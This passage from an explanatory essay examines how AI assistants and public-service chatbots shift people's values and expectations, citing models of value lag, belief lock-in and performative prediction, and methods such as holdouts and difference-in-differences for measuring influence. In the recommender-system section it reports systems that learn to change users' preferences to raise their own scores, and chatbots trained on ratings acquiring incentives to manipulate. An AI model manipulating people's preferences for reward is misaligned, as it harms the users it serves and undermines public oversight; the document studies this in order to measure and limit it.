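The slowdown would be hard to notice because responsive institutions stay close to public opinion. In this example, the public is only 0.027 behind its institutions, compared with 0.08 when institutions ignore opinion, so someone who measured only the gap between law and opinion would think things had improved.

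However, most of the slowdown in this example comes from waiting for public opinion, which halves the rate of change. The AI assistant then reduces it from a half to a third of the original rate. Voters may also prefer institutions that wait for them, even if this makes change slower.

### A central statement of values

Assistants don't learn only from their users. Developers also train them on a central statement of values, such as a written constitution, and a government department might give its chatbot a set of principles. The researchers represent such a statement as a fixed point, *C*, that pulls on every assistant with strength *c*:

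$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\lambda(V-M)+c(C-M)$$

The assistant's estimate settles between the person's values and the central statement, *C*. This steadily pulls the person towards *C* with a strength of αc/(λ + c). With the default parameters and *c* = 0.1, the strength is 0.05. People learn from their own circumstances at the same rate, so they end up halfway between the values that suit them and *C*.

In the researchers' example, the values that suit two communities are +1 and −1, and the statement is at 0. The communities would then end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never spoke to one another.

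When one community is much larger, the smaller one has to move further. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority at +1 and 10% to a minority at −1, and the agency sets its statement at the national average, 0.8. The majority moves from +1 to 0.9, while the minority moves nine times as far, from −1 to −0.1.

The agency wouldn't see this in a new consultation if it looked only at the average. Nine tenths of the public are now at 0.9 and one tenth at −0.1, so the average is still 0.8. The agency could conclude that its statement still represented the public well, when the minority had moved halfway toward the statement. Reporting each group's results separately and comparing them with the previous round would show the change.

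This pull isn't always harmful. A rule that every claimant gets a reason for a refusal should apply to all communities, even one that has learned not to expect reasons. The pull is harder to defend where communities can reasonably differ, such as on how formal a chatbot should be or how much it should involve a claimant's family. The researchers suggest that varying the principles with context might help.

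### Counting the same evidence twice

In the DeepMind model, people lag behind because an assistant remembers their past. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which people and an AI system confirm each other's mistakes. In its model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations of it and listens to the same AI system, which makes its own noisy observations and learns from everyone's current beliefs.

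People treat the AI system's view as independent evidence, when it already contains their own views. Suppose a claimant suspects that appeals rarely succeed and says so to a chatbot. The chatbot learns from many such conversations and tells the next claimants that appeals rarely succeed. Those claimants become more confident and repeat it to the chatbot, although nobody has looked at any more appeals.

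Whether this echo grows depends on how far each side trusts the other. A trust level of 0.2 means treating the other side's evidence as if it were worth a fifth of what it appears to be. For a group of *N*, made up of one AI system and *N* − 1 people, the group locks in a false belief when:

$$(N-1)\times\lambda_1\times\lambda_2>1$$

λ₁ is the AI system's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI system. With 100 people and trust levels of 0.2, the product is 4. Each unit of confidence that people hold comes back to them as 4 units, then as 16, then as 64. New observations arrive at a constant rate, so they soon count for almost nothing compared with the echo of the earliest ones. With trust levels of 0.05, the product is 0.25, the echo shrinks to a quarter each time, and the group finds the right answer in the end.

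Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold with 15 simulated runs at each of three settings. At a product of 0.9, the runs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they also moved towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

In a national service with a million users, trust levels just above 0.001 would be enough to meet the condition. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. If an AI system treated a million users' opinions as one average opinion, λ₁ would be one in a million and the product would equal λ₂. The group would then lock in a false belief only if people trusted the system's evidence more than their own. A public body could therefore reduce the risk by keeping its system from presenting a popular belief as well established just because many people repeat it.

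The proof also concerns questions with a true answer, such as how often appeals succeed. The question of how many appeals people should be allowed has no true answer of that kind. The echo could still make people surer of their views on such a question, but the mathematics can't show that the view they settle on is mistaken.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had the language model GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and issued a summary, and the simulated people updated their beliefs. On all four topics, the group's views converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the average rose from 0.5, close to the middle, to about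 0.9.

Double counting alone can't easily explain that result, because it should make a group too confident in something near its early average, and this group moved far from that average. The simulated people and the authority were all the same language model, so a built-in leaning or readiness to agree may have driven much of the movement. Real people also meet friends, read the news and go through the appeals process themselves.

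### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lay in the tree. For this measure, they left out 97,809 conversations that looked automated and concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

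If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time. It should also start to fall faster whenever a new version of the model arrives, because developers will have trained that version on more recent human data. The findings for the main measure were mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Diversity over time, GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Diversity over time, GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Trend at three dates when a new version arrived | Turned downwards each time |
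| Effect of new versions on individual heavy users | Downwards, but could be chance (p = 0.07) |

The three downward turns are the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because most other influences on users change gradually and wouldn't change the trend on those dates. But the results for one of the three versions were inconsistent across other measures of diversity. In the analysis of individual users, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Among light users, diversity tended to rise with use, perhaps because they were still discovering what the chatbot could do. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell when new versions arrived.

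There are also more ordinary explanations. A new version might attract different requests because it is better at certain tasks, or people may settle into routines. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found that individual users' habits are hard to shift. And people who ask about fewer subjects don't necessarily agree more about them.

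WildChat seems to have some self-selection bias, though Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of any. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations came from people who opted in through Hugging Face, a website used mainly by AI developers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found differences between WildChat's users and Copilot's, and warns that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. WildChat results are even weaker evidence about people who claim benefits. Qiu and colleagues' study gives a reason to watch for falling diversity after each update of a public chatbot, but it doesn't show that lock-in is under way.

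### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining a system on new data isn't guaranteed to bring it closer to what the public expects if the system helped produce that data. The problem is much older than AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

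*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea to machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would make smaller errors, when each is judged after people have reacted to it. The stable and optimal models are usually different.

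One of their examples, a biased coin, works equally well for a benefits office. Suppose the office predicts how many younger claimants will use its app instead of the phone, and promotes the app more heavily where it predicts more use. Without any influence, 70% would choose the app. Each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises actual use by 0.2 points:

$$\text{actual use}=70\%+0.2\times(\text{prediction}-50\%)$$

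The office first predicts that 70% of younger claimants will use the app, and 74% do. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and use rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 75%, the stable point. The prediction is now accurate, but 5 of the 75 percentage points come from the office's own influence.

The stable point is not the most accurate prediction. Error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and each claimant's choice, scored as 1 for the app and 0 for the phone. At the stable point, the error is 0.1875. If the office instead predicts 83.3%, actual app use rises to 76.7% and the error falls to 0.1833. Although this prediction is 6.7 points too high, its error is smaller because more claimants make the same choice, which makes them easier to predict.

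The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". A system learns when it fits its predictions to people as they are, and steers when it changes people so that they are easier to predict. "Optimal" therefore means only that the predictions are accurate. Results on an older measure of success, such as whether claimants get the money they are owed, could be worse at the optimal point than at the stable one. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model receives never contradict it.

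Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the system's influence is weak enough and the measure of error is well-behaved. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) showed that simple retraining can give provably inferior results even when people respond in simple ways.

Missing data are another problem for public services. A benefits office that pays only some applicants never finds out how the others would have used the money. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted people can miss the stable point, and proposes a different training objective that keeps the system within a known distance of it.

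### Can retraining find what people really want?

The newest theory is more encouraging. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that outcomes depend partly on the system's predictions and partly on a stable signal that the system doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video. Hardt proves that if developers limit the size of the predictions in each round, retraining can recover the relative size of the stable signal, even when the system's influence is far stronger. For example, if clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining can still end up ranking items by quality.

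A similar result holds for language models trained partly on their own output. If 10% of the training data in each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human text shrinks by 10% a round, so about a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. By analogy, a modest but steady supply of opinions from people the system hasn't influenced could do a lot to prevent lock-in.

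Hardt also shows how to measure the system's influence from only two rounds of retraining. In the benefits example, the office's first three predictions were 70%, 74% and 74.8%. The predictions rose by 4 points and then by 0.8, and dividing the second change by the first gives 0.2, the exact strength of the feedback. The office can then calculate that 70% would have used the app anyway.

The calculation fails if the public is also changing for other reasons. Suppose the share who would choose the app anyway rises from 70% to 71% before the third prediction. The predictions are then 70%, 74% and 75.8%, and the same division gives 0.45, more than twice the true feedback. Hardt points out this limit, which is serious for a system meant to follow changing expectations.

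Retraining can also rank reforms in the wrong order if the system influences opinions on some more than others. Suppose two reforms would have support scores of 40 and 50 without the system. If feedback is 0.5 for the first reform and 0.2 for the second, ordinary retraining settles at 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80 for the first and 50/(1 − 0.2) = 62.5 for the second, so the less popular reform appears to be the more popular one.

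The theory requires a signal that exists independently of the system. Claimants' ability to read a letter is plausibly independent, but their view of what a government chatbot owes them is less plausibly so, because some will have formed it by using the chatbot. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), which models human thinking, data quality and AI capability together, finds that a feedback loop between people and AI can lead to mutual improvement, a fragile balance or a decline in diversity. In its simulation, heavier reliance on AI pushes the loop towards decline.

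### Do the assumptions fit a public service?

In the DeepMind model, each person has an assistant that adapts only to them and that they use all the time. A public service has one value specification for everybody, and most people deal with it a few times a year, so its influence per step is probably far below 0.1. But it also learns much more slowly, and the extra delay depends on influence divided by learning rate. If both were 0.001 instead of 0.1, people would still end up twice as far behind as without the system. The extra delay would take on the order of a thousand steps to build up, so an agency might well replace the system first.

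If nobody updates the system, people in the model keep falling further behind changes in circumstances. They follow these changes at *w*/(*w* + α) of the full speed, which is a third with the default influence and 98% if influence is 0.001. Slow updates therefore do little harm only if the service has weak influence.

A more basic assumption is that the "right" values are known and come from outside. The researchers acknowledge that their model treats every change in *E*, even an erosion of human rights, as something people ought to adapt to. If circumstances began to reward people for giving up on appeals, an assistant that held them to their old values would be protecting them. This objection undermines the conclusion that influence always makes people worse off, but not the estimate of influence itself, which compares people's values with and without the assistant and doesn't require *E*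 to be good.

The model also holds trust constant where it matters most, in the assistant's influence on people's values (α). People may use an outdated assistant less, but α stays the same even if they stop using it altogether. In reality, a scandal could destroy trust in a benefits system within weeks, which would weaken its influence and speed up recovery. The researchers explore a version in which the assistant's influence falls as people drop behind, but they treat this as a design remedy, not a description of how people behave. Qiu and colleagues extended their own proof to changing trust and found that lock-in still occurs if trust changes slowly and stays high enough, but the proof doesn't cover a sudden collapse of trust.

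The DeepMind simulations don't include births or deaths either, so they apply only within one generation and leave out newcomers who have never known another system.

The researchers chose the default values for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. The lag doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 because they set influence equal to the assistant's learning rate. If influence were a hundredth of the learning rate, the lag would rise only from 0.04 to 0.0404, and no survey could detect the difference. An agency would have to measure its own system's influence to know which case it was in.

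## Measuring and limiting a system's influence on the public

A survey can show what people expect of a public service today. To measure how much an AI system has changed those expectations, an agency also needs to know what people would expect if the system had never been introduced. It can estimate this only from people who resemble the system's users but haven't been exposed to it, and keeping such a group is much easier than recreating one later.

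### Building a comparison before launch

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises evaluators to consider randomised experiments first, because an agency has unusual control over who gets a digital service and when. It also suggests surveying users before and after to see whether their attitudes changed, but these surveys need to ask the right questions. In one of the guidance's invented examples, the evaluators of a chatbot on a government website treat higher satisfaction and fewer calls to the help centre as signs of success, but calls could also fall because people no longer expect anyone to help.

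If an agency releases a system area by area, it can compare public expectations in areas that have the system with those in areas still waiting. If it chooses the order at random, early and late areas differ only by chance. If it starts where local managers are keenest, expectations there may already have been different before the release. The comparison ends when the last area joins, so a two-year release can't reveal influence that takes ten years to build up.

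To measure a system's influence over several years, an agency could hold out 2% of claimants, chosen at random. Caseworkers would decide their claims for three years, and then another 2% would replace them. Both groups must receive what the law entitles them to, so the agency can vary who decides the claims but not the rules. It also has to keep paying for the old service. Holding out individuals misses influence that spreads between people. If a whole town comes to see automated decisions as normal, held-out claimants will pick up that norm from their neighbours. Comparing areas with and without the system would capture this.

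An agency that can't deny anyone access to a chatbot can measure its influence by randomising who is encouraged to use it. Suppose an invitation raises use from 10% to 30%, and the share of people who want a human adviser is 2 percentage points lower among those invited. If the invitation affected expectations only through use of the chatbot, then using it lowered that share by 2/0.2 = 10 points among the people the invitation persuaded to try it. Distinguishing a 2-point difference from chance would take about 5,000 people in each group. The assumption is also doubtful, since an official letter promoting a chatbot may itself suggest that software is the normal way to get help.

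All these designs work better if researchers question a panel of people before launch and again afterwards. Researchers can't collect the pre-launch answers later, and according to the guidance, a baseline is hard to define when AI makes a new activity possible. Questions about principles, such as who should decide a benefit claim, will stay relevant longer than questions about a particular product. Repeated questioning can also change the panel members' views. *Constructive Alignment* cites decades of research in which people formed preferences partly in response to the question. Comparing the panel with a fresh sample each year would show whether its views had moved away from those of the wider public.

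An independent body should run these surveys. Claimants may hesitate to criticise the office that pays them, and the office has an interest in finding little influence. A national statistics office could fix the questions, the comparison group and the method of analysis before launch, and publish the results whatever they were. In one of the guidance's examples, the team delivering the system helps with the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. This speeds up improvements, but it's a poor way to measure influence that the team may not want to find.

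### Difference-in-differences, and what spillover does to it

Suppose a benefits agency introduces automated decisions in the North in 2027 and in the South in 2030. An independent survey asks whether a person should make the final decision on every claim. The figures are invented:

| Share who say a person should decide | 2026 | 2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (automated from 2027) | 70% | 58% | −12 |
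| South (not yet automated) | 66% | 63% | −3 |

The fall of 12 points in the North overstates the influence if opinion was changing anyway. The 5-point gap between the regions in 2029 understates it, because the North started 4 points higher. Difference-in-differences subtracts the South's change from the North's:

$$(58-70)-(63-66)=-9$$

The unexposed baseline for the North in 2029 is therefore 70 − 3 = 67%, and the system's estimated influence is −9 points. If each figure came from a separate random sample of 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −15 to −3. Chance differences between the regions' histories would widen it, so comparing ten regions is much better than comparing two.

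The method assumes that both regions would have changed equally without the system. Earlier surveys can partly test this. If support had already been falling 3 points faster in the North over each three-year period before 2026, about 3 of the 9 points are probably due to the older trend.

Spillover is harder to correct. People in the South read about the system, and some have relatives in the North who use it. Suppose that support would have fallen by 1 point in both regions anyway, and that the system took another 11 points off in the North and 2 in the South. The survey would record exactly the figures in the table, but the true influence in the North would be −11:

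$$\text{estimate}=\text{influence in the North}-\text{spillover in the South}=-11-(-2)=-9$$

The estimate understates the influence when spillover is in the same direction and overstates it when spillover is in the opposite direction. If reports of wrong decisions in the North had instead raised the South's support for human decisions by 2 points, the estimate would be −13.

Researchers can look for spillover by comparing southern towns near the border with remote ones. If support fell by 5 points near the border and 1 point in the remote towns, the remote towns are probably the better comparison. This method can't detect spillover from national news, which reaches every town. Once the South has the system, it is also a poor comparison for regions that join later, because the system's influence in the South may still be growing.

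### Predicting influence and penalising it

These comparisons can detect influence only after people have experienced it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating a recommender system's influence before it is deployed. Recommender systems, like the one in Bob's example, choose which videos, posts or products a person sees.

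The researchers trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had offered users and what they had picked. The network learned to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences would develop. By feeding the predictions back into the network, the researchers could simulate how users would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed.

They then needed a way to judge those changes. Instead of defining bad influence, they chose two reference points that they considered fairly safe: the preferences users started with, and those they would develop if recommendations were random. The second was a stand-in for having no recommender at all. During training, the system's score at each step was:

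$$\hat r(u_{\text{now}})+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_{\text{start}})+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_{\text{random}})$$

Each term measures how well the chosen item suits one version of the user, and ν₁ and ν₂ weight the two reference points. An item that appeals only to a user the system has changed scores lower than one that would have appealed to them anyway.

The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. With equal weights on the three terms, the results were:

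| Recommender | Judged by users as they became | As they started | As they would be with random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty pleased the users it had changed, but its choices had negative value by either reference point. The penalty largely fixed this. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, though it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. A company that sells advertising would probably not accept that loss voluntarily, but a public service has no need to maximise engagement.

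Those figures come from systems trained and scored using the simulated users' true preferences. The researchers repeated the test with the neural network's estimates of those preferences, as a real operator would have to. The estimates ranked the systems correctly but made the unpenalised one look much safer than it was, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. On this evidence, such a model could help an agency choose between two designs, but not measure how much influence either would have.

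The simulation was limited in that Carroll and colleagues designed it to reward manipulation and assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. They also acknowledged that a short list of safe changes penalises harmless or beneficial changes that are not on it. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues included the random-recommendation idea among the eight objectives they found inadequate. Subsequent research found similar incentives to manipulate in chatbots trained on user ratings.

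A benefits office also has no equivalent of random recommendations, because it can't make random decisions to find out how claimants would develop. The earlier service, run by caseworkers, is a more sensible reference point. Claimants make few choices for a network to learn from, so surveys and staggered releases are likely to be more informative.

### Ways to lower influence, and what they cost

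An agency can stop rewarding its system for changing people by leaving satisfaction ratings out of training and judging new versions by legal test cases and the opinions of people who haven't used the service. This doesn't require predicting anyone's preferences. The drawback is that the system learns less from its users, who know most about how it works in practice.

A penalty lowers a version's score according to how much it influences public expectations. Suppose version A scores 80 for quality and moves expectations by 2 points, while version B scores 86 and moves them by 9. If the penalty deducts 1 point of quality for each point of influence, A wins by 78 to 77. If it deducts half a point, B wins by 81.5 to 79. Someone has to decide how much to deduct. The penalty also treats all influence alike, so if B changed expectations by teaching people that they could appeal, choosing A would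 be a mistake. It would be better to investigate the measured influence than to subtract it automatically.

Showing people alternatives helps them see a design as a choice. A chatbot that won't recommend a benefit could mention that an adviser will, or that a neighbouring country's service does. This makes answers longer, and the agency still influences people by choosing which alternatives to show.

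Keeping a human route costs more than using software alone. If 200,000 people claim each year, 10% of them choose a caseworker, and a decision costs £40 by hand and £5 by software, the route adds £700,000 a year. In return, claimants can compare the two services, and a sudden rise in requests for a caseworker is a sign to the agency that something is wrong. These benefits disappear if the agency lets the wait for a caseworker grow so long that nobody chooses one.

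Varying outputs can prevent one phrasing or one order of options from becoming the standard. It also gives researchers data from many different designs, which a model of how people respond needs to predict the effect of a new one. But an agency can vary only the presentation, because two claimants with the same facts must get the same decision. Even differences in wording make complaints harder to investigate.

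The DeepMind researchers behind *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggest lowering influence when the world changes. They let the assistant's influence α fall as the gap *g* between a person's values and current circumstances grows:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=-\eta\,\alpha\,g^2+\rho\,(\alpha_{\text{target}}-\alpha)$$

The first term reduces influence while the person is behind, and η sets how strongly. The second returns it to a target level at rate ρ. For a constant gap, influence settles at:

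$$\alpha=\frac{\rho\,\alpha_{\text{target}}}{\rho+\eta g^2}$$

With a target of 0.8, ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.45, a gap of 1 reduces influence to 0.08, a tenth of its target. When the gap shrinks to 0.1, influence rises back towards 0.73.

The rule can fail at that point if the assistant learns slowly. Suppose circumstances move from 0 to 1, and the person has reached 0.9 while the assistant's estimate of their values is still at 0.2. If influence has recovered to 0.3, the assistant pulls the person back by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the next step, while experience moves them forward by only 0.005. The rule reduces influence again as the person falls behind, so they don't get stuck, but they lose progress they had already made. The researchers avoid this by making the assistant learn faster whenever the gap is large, but caution that such rapid adjustments could make a real system swing back and forth.

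In practice, nobody can measure the gap directly, so an agency would have to rely on signs such as a new law, a scandal or a sudden shift in an independent survey. It could respond by offering options instead of recommendations, sending more cases to staff and consulting the public early. The rule, like the model behind it, applies equally to good and bad changes, so it should not weaken a duty to tell people about their rights.

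### Should a public system govern how preferences form?

A more ambitious proposal is to make the formation of preferences part of what alignment means. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented *Constructive Alignment* at a workshop in January 2026 and released it more widely in July. They argue that people's preferences operate on several levels, change over time and form partly through interaction with technology. A system should therefore try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They suggest five:

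| Limit | What it requires | Possible use in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments | Don't push a quick payment on someone whose plan to retrain it would undermine |
| Reflective endorsement | People should approve of the process when they look back on it | Ask claimants about it a year later |
| Bounded influence | Keep changes in preferences within a set distance of a baseline | Compare users with claimants served by caseworkers |
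| Epistemic integrity | Don't worsen factual mistakes that shape preferences | Don't leave people thinking that appeals fail more often than they do |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep people's options open when it's unclear what they want | Don't close the phone line because few people ring it |

Reflective endorsement alone would permit Bob's conversion into a conspiracy theorist, since he approves of it afterwards. Bounded influence is meant to prevent such cases. At each time *t*, it measures the distance Δ between the preferences people are expected to have with the system and those they would have under a baseline, then sets two limits:

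$$\sum_t \Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}$$

The baseline doesn't have to be the absence of any service. For an educational system, for instance, *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor.

The formula needs work before an agency could use it for ten years. The second limit caps the distance from the baseline, although the paper describes it as a restriction on speed, so it allows a sudden jump of 5 points as readily as a gradual one. A speed limit would restrict the change in Δ from one year to the next. The total budget counts a lasting change again every year, so a system that moved expectations by 3 points in its first year and had no further effect would exceed a budget of 20 points in its seventh year. If an agency applied the formula to the public's average, a system that raised expectations by 10 points in half the public and lowered them by 10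 in the other half would appear to have no influence.

Kanwal and Tran sketch a method but have not tested it, and they don't specify how large the limits should be. They think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, which seems right. A chatbot that people use twice a year doesn't need the same controls as one that manages their benefits.

A more basic objection applies when a government runs the system, because a democratic government answers to its citizens' judgement and weakens that control if it manages how they form their judgements. Ministers would clearly benefit if citizens expected less. An agency would also have to estimate each person's values from their behaviour to apply these limits individually, so it could end up with a file on every claimant's beliefs. People who need benefits couldn't avoid this because they can't get them elsewhere.

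Kanwal and Tran's general reply is that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". Schools teach tolerance and civic participation, and public health campaigns try to change how people feel about smoking. An automated benefits office will affect expectations even if no one measures the effect, and refusing to measure it would hide it from voters.

This is a good argument for measuring and limiting influence, but a weaker one for steering people towards better values. Legislators and parents can see and dispute a school curriculum, and a health campaign is public. But a chatbot talks to each person privately, and no outsider sees all the conversations. This difference matters when *Constructive Alignment* goes beyond limiting influence. It notes that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that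 intervention may then be necessary to protect people's agency. A government allowed to intervene on these grounds could classify its opponents' values as harmful.

A public service could adopt part of the proposal without taking on the power to decide what citizens ought to value. It could publish a limit on its influence, correct factual mistakes and keep alternatives open. Anonymous surveys would be enough to check whether it stayed within that limit, so the agency wouldn't need to estimate any individual's values. A government that wants to change people's attitudes can use a school curriculum or an open campaign, where opponents can answer it.

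### When everyone has used the system for years

Suppose an automated benefits system has run nationwide for ten years without a held-out group, and 55% of the public now say a person should decide every claim. Researchers can no longer observe what the public would have said without exposure to the system, but several kinds of evidence can still narrow the range of plausible answers.

To estimate a system's influence on public opinion, an agency can start with earlier surveys, if any asked the right question. Suppose that 80% of people wanted a person to decide eight years before launch, 76% did at launch, and 55% do now, ten years after launch. If the earlier decline of half a point a year had continued, the figure would now be 71%, which implies an influence of −16 points. But opinion could have changed course for other reasons. If the annual change without the system could have been anywhere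 from zero to −1.5 points, the figure would now be between 61% and 76% without the system, which implies an influence between −6 and −21 points. The agency wouldn't know the size of the influence, but it would have grounds for thinking that the system had lowered support for human decisions.

Records from when the system was first released may also help. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* gives another invented example, in which every general practice in England already uses a health system and the evaluators have no purpose-made baseline. They use routine records from the year when only 300 practices had the system to compare those practices' patients with similar patients elsewhere. A benefits agency could do the same with old records of appeals, complaints and requests for a caseworker. However, these records show only what people did, and someone who stopped appealing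 may still think they had a right to appeal.

Other countries provide a comparison that doesn't depend on the agency's own records. The synthetic control method combines several of them into a weighted average that matches the home country before the system could affect opinion. Suppose that at launch 80% of people in country A, 70% in country B and 76% at home wanted a person to decide. Weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B match the home figure. If the figures are now 74% in A, 65% in B and 55% at home, the weighted average is 70.4%, and the estimated influence is −15.4 points. A real analysis would match a series of earlier surveys, since many combinations can match a single year. The method also fails if A and B have automated their own services, or if their citizens use the same commercial chatbots, because the estimate then misses any influence all three countries share.

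An agency could also create a new comparison group by withdrawing the system from people chosen at random. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which researchers studied what happened when people lost access to Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. An experiment is therefore possible even when much of the public already uses a technology. But if ten years of automation have changed what claimants think they are owed, that belief may survive six months with a caseworker. A small effect would then mean either that the system had little influence or that its influence was lasting.

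A deliberative panel could test whether people keep their current expectations after trying a real alternative. Its members could use a caseworker-run service for several weeks, hear from people who remember the old system and from officials abroad, and then say what they expect. This wouldn't reveal what the public would have thought without the AI system, since the panel members grew used to it like everyone else. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system should sometimes follow the preferences people form after considering all the information, even if they later decide with less thought.

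If most panel members still accept automated decisions and can explain why, the agency has better reason to treat that acceptance as their own standard. If many ask for a caseworker, the earlier survey probably measured what people were used to. If the panel is split, the agency should keep the human option open. It can still remove that option later, but once people have forgotten the option existed, it is hard to get them to expect it again.
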